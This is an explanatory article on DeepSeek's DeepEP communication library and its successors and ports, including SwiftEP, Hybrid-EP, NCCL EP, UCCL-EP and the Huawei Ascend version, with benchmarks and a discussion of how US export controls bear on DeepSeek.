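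SwiftEP, a modified DeepEP, lets the model write its results straight into memory that the network card can read, which removes many of the copies. It also uses the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), a copying unit that Nvidia introduced with Hopper, for NVLink transfers. Removing the copies initially reduced bandwidth by up to 85%, because the card had to collect many small pieces from a large area of memory. Spreading the work over several connections recovered most of the loss. The finished version needed 12 SMs at EP 16 and 8 at EP 32, and its bandwidth was up to 119.7% higher than DeepEP's. Serving DeepSeek-R1 on 16 GPUs, it processed 21.2% more prompt tokens per second.

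The complaint about bandwidth was partly out of date by the time it appeared. Li and colleagues profiled the first public version of DeepEP, which predated Tencent's own improvements of April 2025. The later version in the GIN tests delivered about 85 gigabytes a second at EP 16. Half of that traffic stayed inside each server, so each network card carried about 42 gigabytes a second, out of a possible 50. The complaint about SMs still applied to that version.

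V2 addresses both. According to the README, it needs only 4 to 6 SMs for training like DeepSeek-V3's, down from 24, with equal or better speed. On an H800, that cuts communication's share of the SMs from 18% to between 3 and 5%. Peak performance is "up to 1.3x" that of the first version. On Hopper GPUs, V2 dispatched 90 gigabytes a second at EP 16 with 12 SMs and 61 at EP 32 with 6, or about 45 per network card in both cases. On a single server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, it reached 643 gigabytes a second over NVLink with 24 SMs and 726, or 13% more, with 64.

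DeepSeek made these measurements itself, on at most 32 GPUs, although V2 supports up to 2,048. V2's buffers use more GPU memory than the first version's, and it no longer supports the low-latency mode that occupied no SMs while tokens were in transit. Anyone who relies on that mode for decoding presumably has to keep using the legacy kernels, and therefore NVSHMEM.

### Nvidia's own versions

Nvidia engineers had also been working on the SM problem. Their library, Hybrid-EP, is available as a branch of the DeepEP repository. Nvidia's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel*, a blog post from February 2026, describes how each SM runs its own complete pipeline. Some warps read tokens into the SM's fast local memory, others send them over the network, and others use TMA to write them over NVLink to GPUs in the same server. On four H100 servers, about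 4 SMs were enough to bring the network cards close to their maximum bandwidth.

Nvidia reports that DeepSeek-V3 trained 14% faster with Hybrid-EP than with DeepEP, at 943 trillion operations per second per GPU compared with 829. Nvidia ran the test on Grace Blackwell systems, which connect many more than eight GPUs by NVLink, whereas DeepSeek wrote the first DeepEP for servers with eight. Nvidia's post also predates DeepEP V2, so the 14% figure doesn't compare Hybrid-EP with DeepSeek's current code.

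Nvidia then began to build expert parallelism into NCCL. *NCCL EP*, from March 2026, takes its low-latency kernels from DeepEP and its high-throughput kernels from Hybrid-EP, and runs both on GIN. It also wastes less memory than DeepEP's low-latency design. A sender transmits each token once per destination GPU instead of once per expert, with the routing information attached, and results come back into tightly packed slots. For *E* experts, *N* GPUs and *K* experts per token, the buffers shrink by a factor of 2*E* / (*N* + *K*), which is about 14 with 512 experts, 64 GPUs and 8 experts per token.

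NCCL EP was still experimental. When the serving software vLLM ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, throughput was 7 to 10% lower with NCCL EP than with DeepEP on NVSHMEM. On 32 GPUs, for example, it was 563 tokens a second against 617. The paper's conclusion nevertheless calls the two "on par". The paper rules out GIN as the explanation for the gap and points to NCCL EP's combine kernel as one cause.

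### A CPU between the GPU and the network card

All of these versions require Nvidia GPUs, and most also require Nvidia network cards. Amazon's cloud uses its own cards, called EFA, and the official DeepEP could not run on them when Mao and colleagues wrote their paper. If GPUs send commands directly to network cards, engineers have to make every type of GPU work with every type of card, which means twelve combinations for three types of GPU and four types of card. A CPU can already operate nearly all of these cards through a standard Linux interface, so if the commands go through the CPU, engineers only have to write the three GPU versions.

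Mao and colleagues' system, UCCL-EP (UEP in the paper), works this way. Its authors include employees of AMD, Amazon and Broadcom, which all sell alternatives to Nvidia hardware. Finn (2026) explains in the blog post *UCCL-EP* that DeepEP's kernels compile with few changes because UCCL-EP provides functions with the same names as NVSHMEM's internal ones. The kernels need three things from the network: a put, a signal that arrives after the data, and confirmation that earlier writes have finished.

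Inside these functions, the GPU sends a 16-byte command to a CPU proxy, much as NVSHMEM does without IBGDA. The command contains the type of operation, the destination GPU, the size and two offsets, from which the proxy calculates the full addresses. Each GPU's proxy has up to four threads, because a single thread was too slow.

Amazon's cards pose a further problem because they may deliver messages out of order and have no atomic operations. A token count could therefore arrive before the tokens themselves. UCCL-EP uses a 32-bit field that travels with each RDMA write to tell the receiving CPU what has arrived. If a sender's count for an expert is three and only two tokens have arrived, the CPU holds back the count until the third arrives. UCCL-EP uses sequence numbers in the same way for the high-throughput kernels, which depend on the order of updates to their ring buffers. UCCL-EP also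 tested making the sender wait for confirmation before sending the count, but this was slower because it added a round trip.

The detour adds little time when batches are large. With 32 H100s and Nvidia's own network cards, UCCL-EP's high-throughput dispatch time was within 5% of the original DeepEP's. In the low-latency mode UCCL-EP was slower than DeepEP, because the detour makes up a larger share of the time for small messages. It also raised average CPU utilisation from 8% to 22% in the serving tests on Amazon's network. The UCCL-EP paper describes this as acceptable because GPU servers usually have many idle cores.

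The original DeepEP did not run on Amazon's network, so the comparison there is with other software. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32 H200s processed 62,000 tokens a second with UCCL-EP and 44,000 with NCCL. With DeepSeek-R1 on 16 GPUs, UCCL-EP's advantage was only about 5%. In June 2026 UCCL-EP did not yet run on Slingshot, the network of the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, though Finn was working on support for it.

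### Other makers' GPUs

A CPU proxy removes the dependence on particular network cards, but the kernels still contain instructions for Nvidia GPUs. V2 still requires a Hopper GPU or another that supports the same PTX instructions. The setting that turns off the first version's risky load instruction now applies only to the legacy methods. SwiftEP and Hybrid-EP gained much of their speed from TMA, which ties them more closely to Nvidia's hardware.

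To run on AMD GPUs, UCCL-EP's developers replaced the PTX instructions with equivalents from ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. They adapted the kernels to groups of 64 threads instead of 32 and used ordinary processor blocks for the copying that TMA does on Nvidia chips. AMD GPUs also support fewer of these thread groups, so the developers merged DeepEP's coordinators into its receivers. The port and the support for Amazon's cards took three person-months in total. When training a shortened DeepSeek-V3 on 128 AMD MI300X GPUs, UCCL-EP processed 7 to 45% more tokens per second than RCCL, AMD's version of NCCL. This shows that DeepEP's design is useful on AMD hardware, but the experiment included no Nvidia system, so it doesn't show how the two companies' chips compare.

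AMD has its own library, MORI, and DeepSeek's README links to a branch of DeepEP that uses it for the low-latency mode. MORI keeps the direct path from GPU to network card. When Mao and colleagues tested it, it officially supported only Nvidia's network cards, so AMD GPU users still needed Nvidia hardware for the network. MORI was faster than UCCL-EP with small batches but slower at the high-throughput combine.

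The earliest of these ports, a fork for GPUs made by the Chinese company Moore Threads, appeared in March 2025, a month after DeepEP's release. It uses the company's MUSA software instead of CUDA and its MTLink connections instead of NVLink, with an RDMA network between servers.

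## September 2026: DeepEP on Huawei's Ascend, and the dispute over export controls

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released a version of DeepEP for Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips. Other groups had written the earlier ports to non-Nvidia chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists six packages that gained Ascend support at the same time: DeepEP, the programming language TileLang, and libraries for matrix multiplication (DeepGEMM), attention (FlashMLA), data selection (DeepSelect) and routine vector operations (TileKernels). DeepSeek said that each matched a component it had already published for Nvidia's platform. DeepSeek and Huawei had also worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to Reuters (*DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026).

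### One network instead of two

DeepEP's original high-throughput kernels send tokens over InfiniBand first and then over NVLink. Huawei's large systems, called supernodes, don't have this split. *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026), a report on the newer Ascend 960, explains that a single protocol, UnifiedBus, connects all the components and that a chip can access memory in another server. Ascend 950 supernodes also have a common address space, according to 智东西's *打破“算力存储通信”三堵墙，昇腾超节点给出十万亿大模型训推“最优解* (2026).

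| Job | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Link inside a server | NVLink | UnifiedBus |
| Network between servers | InfiniBand | UnifiedBus within a supernode; UnifiedBus or RDMA over Ethernet between supernodes |
| Collective communication | NCCL | HCCL |
| Low-level programming | CUDA C++ and PTX | Ascend C, part of Huawei's CANN software |

DeepSeek did not name a replacement for NVSHMEM in its announcement, but a common address space lets hardware handle much of what NVSHMEM does. A GPU in one of DeepSeek's H800 servers can write directly to only seven others and needs a network card to reach the rest. In a 128-chip supernode, each chip could in principle write directly to all 127 others, without forwarding.

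Huawei had already run expert parallelism this way in 2025, when it served DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384, an older system that joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 CPUs over UnifiedBus. To dispatch a token, a chip's vector cores wrote it directly into another chip's memory. Decoding ran on 160 chips with two dies each, and each of the 320 dies held one expert. By Huawei's figures, a chip generated 1,943 tokens a second when users could wait up to 50 milliseconds for each token, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds.

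DeepSeek's production system uses the 950DT, a variant of Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei puts the 950DT's interconnect bandwidth at 2 terabytes a second, according to 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026). If that counts both directions, as Nvidia's headline figures do, it is five times the H800's NVLink bandwidth and slightly more than the B200's. The 2022 US limit slowed the links on chips that Nvidia sold to China, but it doesn't apply to the links Huawei designs for its own chips.

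### What TileLang contributes

Kernels that contain PTX run only on Nvidia GPUs, so DeepSeek uses TileLang to support other chips. A programmer writes Python-like code that divides a calculation into blocks of data, called tiles. The code specifies which level of the chip's memory holds each tile, how to share out the work, and how far copying and computing should overlap. The compiler then adds the data movement and synchronisation, and a separate back end for each family of chips translates the result into native code, which on Ascend is Ascend C. According to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, a Peking University team started TileLang on top of TVM, an existing open-source compiler, and a matrix multiplication takes about 30 lines in TileLang, compared with more than 500 in CUDA.

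DeepSeek wrote most of the kernels for training its V4 models in TileLang, and it says each of these kernels now has a fast Ascend version, according to 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*.

Tiles describe work inside a chip, not communication between chips, so 雷峰网 is too generous about communication when it advertises TileLang as one set of code for every chip. DeepSeek keeps the Ascend versions of DeepEP and DeepGEMM in separate repositories, while FlashMLA and TileKernels each have one repository for both platforms. DeepSeek's engineers probably had to rewrite much of DeepEP. The rest of the training software needs similar work, since HCCL differs from NCCL in interface, performance and fault handling. A badly adapted collective operation can ruin a training run without producing an error message.

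### Near the limit of a slower chip

In its September announcement, DeepSeek described the libraries' performance as close to the hardware limit in several key tests. It gave figures for DeepEP-Ascend in a late November update. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepEP-Ascend reached 90 to 95% of the physical bandwidth limit on 8 to 32 chips. That is a good result, but the figures don't cover the 64 to 128 chips that DeepSeek uses for decoding (卜, *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*).

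FlashMLA runs close to the hardware limit on the Ascend chip, but at less than a third of its speed on Nvidia's B200. In prefill, the Ascend version reached 425 trillion operations a second, or 98.5% of the limit, up from 410 trillion at its release, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026). The same library reaches 1,350 trillion on the B200.

On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend, along with two hours of live measurements. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A cache already held 97.2% of the input, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). The wait was this short because the chips had to process only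 about 2,800 new tokens per request.

DeepSeek compared these results with those of an unnamed rival system, which took 205 milliseconds to produce the first token. At off-peak prices, each Ascend card brought in 117.9 yuan an hour, 37% of the rival card's 318.1. 赵 infers that the rival was Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that the published code leaves out the service's cache system and the balancing of load between copies of the model.

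DeepSeek has also published charts that compare the two chips under identical settings, with the experts spread over 64 cards. A contributor read the values off the charts for 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*:

| Requests per card at once | Ascend 950DT, tokens/s per card | B200, tokens/s per card | Ascend as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
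| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The Ascend chip has half the B200's memory bandwidth and 18% of its 8-bit computing power. At eight requests per card, neither chip is fully used, and the result depends mostly on delays that software can reduce. As requests are added, the B200 has spare capacity to handle them, but the Ascend chip soon reaches its limit. Running only eight requests per card would be too expensive for a busy service. The contributor estimates from the live speed of 138 tokens a second that DeepSeek runs about 64 requests per card. At that load, the Ascend chip has just under half the B200's throughput. In prefill, its throughput was about 37% of the B200's regardless of batch size.

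### Training is the harder test

The evidence on training is weaker. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the model's parameters, which is demanding for the communication software. But post-training refines a model that has already been pre-trained, and it normally takes far less computing than pre-training.

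Shan and Patel nevertheless expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They describe the partnership as a trade, because DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips can train and run frontier models. They consider Huawei's software already mature and point to political pressure for a fully Chinese supply chain.

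For inference, the forecast looks plausible. DeepSeek has ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for $2.56 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that 雷峰网 cites, with deliveries starting no earlier than the last quarter of 2026. At 37% of a B200's throughput, they would match the throughput of about 59,000 B200s. For training, DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia in September. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that training on Huawei's or other Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and had to succeed.

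Supply problems could disrupt the schedule. Shan and Patel write that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sells the chip in several weaker variants. The variants may explain why Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists the Ascend 950 at 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, while the comparison with the B200 uses 1,560 trillion for the 950DT.

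### What the export rules cover

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department replaced the link-speed test that Nvidia had met with the H800 with limits on computing power and computing power per unit of chip area. These covered the H800, and Nvidia responded with the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 too. In May it warned companies that using Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips could violate US rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. In August it began granting H20 licences under a deal that gave the US government 15% of the revenue. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January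 2026 the department began reviewing applications case by case. Export limits were still affecting purchases in December 2026, when Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly moving parts of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, as Faisal notes.

None of these measures stops a Chinese company from using NVSHMEM. The chip rules also cover software for developing or producing the restricted chips, but NVSHMEM is for using them. US export regulations generally exempt source code that anyone can download, apart from some encryption software, and Nvidia publishes NVSHMEM's code on GitHub. DeepSeek's difficulty was getting the chips that NVSHMEM runs on.

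### Did DeepSeek bypass CUDA?

In January 2025 the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA by programming in PTX. The story was based on the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which said that the communication kernels used customised PTX instructions, reducing their use of a shared cache and their interference with other SMs. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, went further that month, saying that DeepSeek had set aside 20 of the H800's SMs for communication and that this was impossible in CUDA.

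This is wrong on both counts. PTX is part of the CUDA platform. Nvidia's compiler translates CUDA C++ into PTX, which is then translated into machine code, and programmers can also insert PTX instructions by hand, as DeepSeek did. Most of DeepEP is ordinary CUDA C++, including the code that assigns each SM and warp its role. The hand-written PTX, including the risky load instruction, and NVSHMEM both tied the library more closely to Nvidia.

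Nvidia doesn't seem to have regarded DeepSeek as a defector either. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers about a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips, and that they suggested design changes. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) repeats the anecdote and places the visit around the release of V3 in late 2024. DeepSeek did eventually publish a version of DeepEP that needs no CUDA, but only with the Ascend release, 20 months after the headlines.

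### Did the controls cause the efficiency?

Thompson also argued that DeepSeek's design decisions for V3 made sense only for a company limited to the H800. He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and spent less effort on saving bandwidth.

Some decisions do fit this account. Zhao and colleagues write that in training they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix calculations across GPUs, because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. They might have used it with full-speed NVLink.

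The argument is weak for the best-known example, the rule that a token may go to at most four servers. The rule reduces traffic on the network cards, which are the same in H100 clusters. It is even more attractive on an H100, because an H100's NVLink is nominally nine times as fast as its network card, while an H800's is four times as fast. DeepSeek would have had good reason to write something like DeepEP even without export controls.

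Companies with unrestricted access to chips have used the same methods. Google trained GShard, a 600-billion-parameter MoE model, on 2,048 of its own chips in 2020, two years before the controls. OpenAI used H100s to train gpt-oss, the MoE models it released in 2025. Nvidia, which has little reason to economise on its own GPUs, built Hybrid-EP and NCCL EP. The controls probably made each saving more valuable to DeepSeek, but the size of that effect is a guess because nobody can observe what the same engineers would have done with 50,000 H100s.

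### Does efficiency defeat the controls?

When DeepSeek's low training costs became news in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He credited DeepSeek with real advances, including in MoE, but thought V3's cost was roughly in line with the industry's normal rate of improvement. He argued that companies spend such savings on training more capable models, so an efficient method is worth most to whoever has the most chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei has an interest in the controls.

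Huang has the opposite interest, because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. He also said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

DeepSeek's own remarks support Amodei on efficiency. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having had less computing power for training than its leading competitors. The Ascend results also support Amodei. Once a kernel runs at 98.5% of a chip's limit, better programming can add at most another 1.5%, and further gains require a different algorithm, a better chip or more chips.

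Huang predicted that the controls would strengthen a rival supplier, an argument that doesn't depend on efficiency. DeepSeek's engineers are now improving Huawei's software and giving the results away. Whether their work makes up for the missing Nvidia chips depends largely on how many Ascend 950s Huawei can produce. According to 雷峰网, the US controls that pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei also limit how fast Huawei can expand production.
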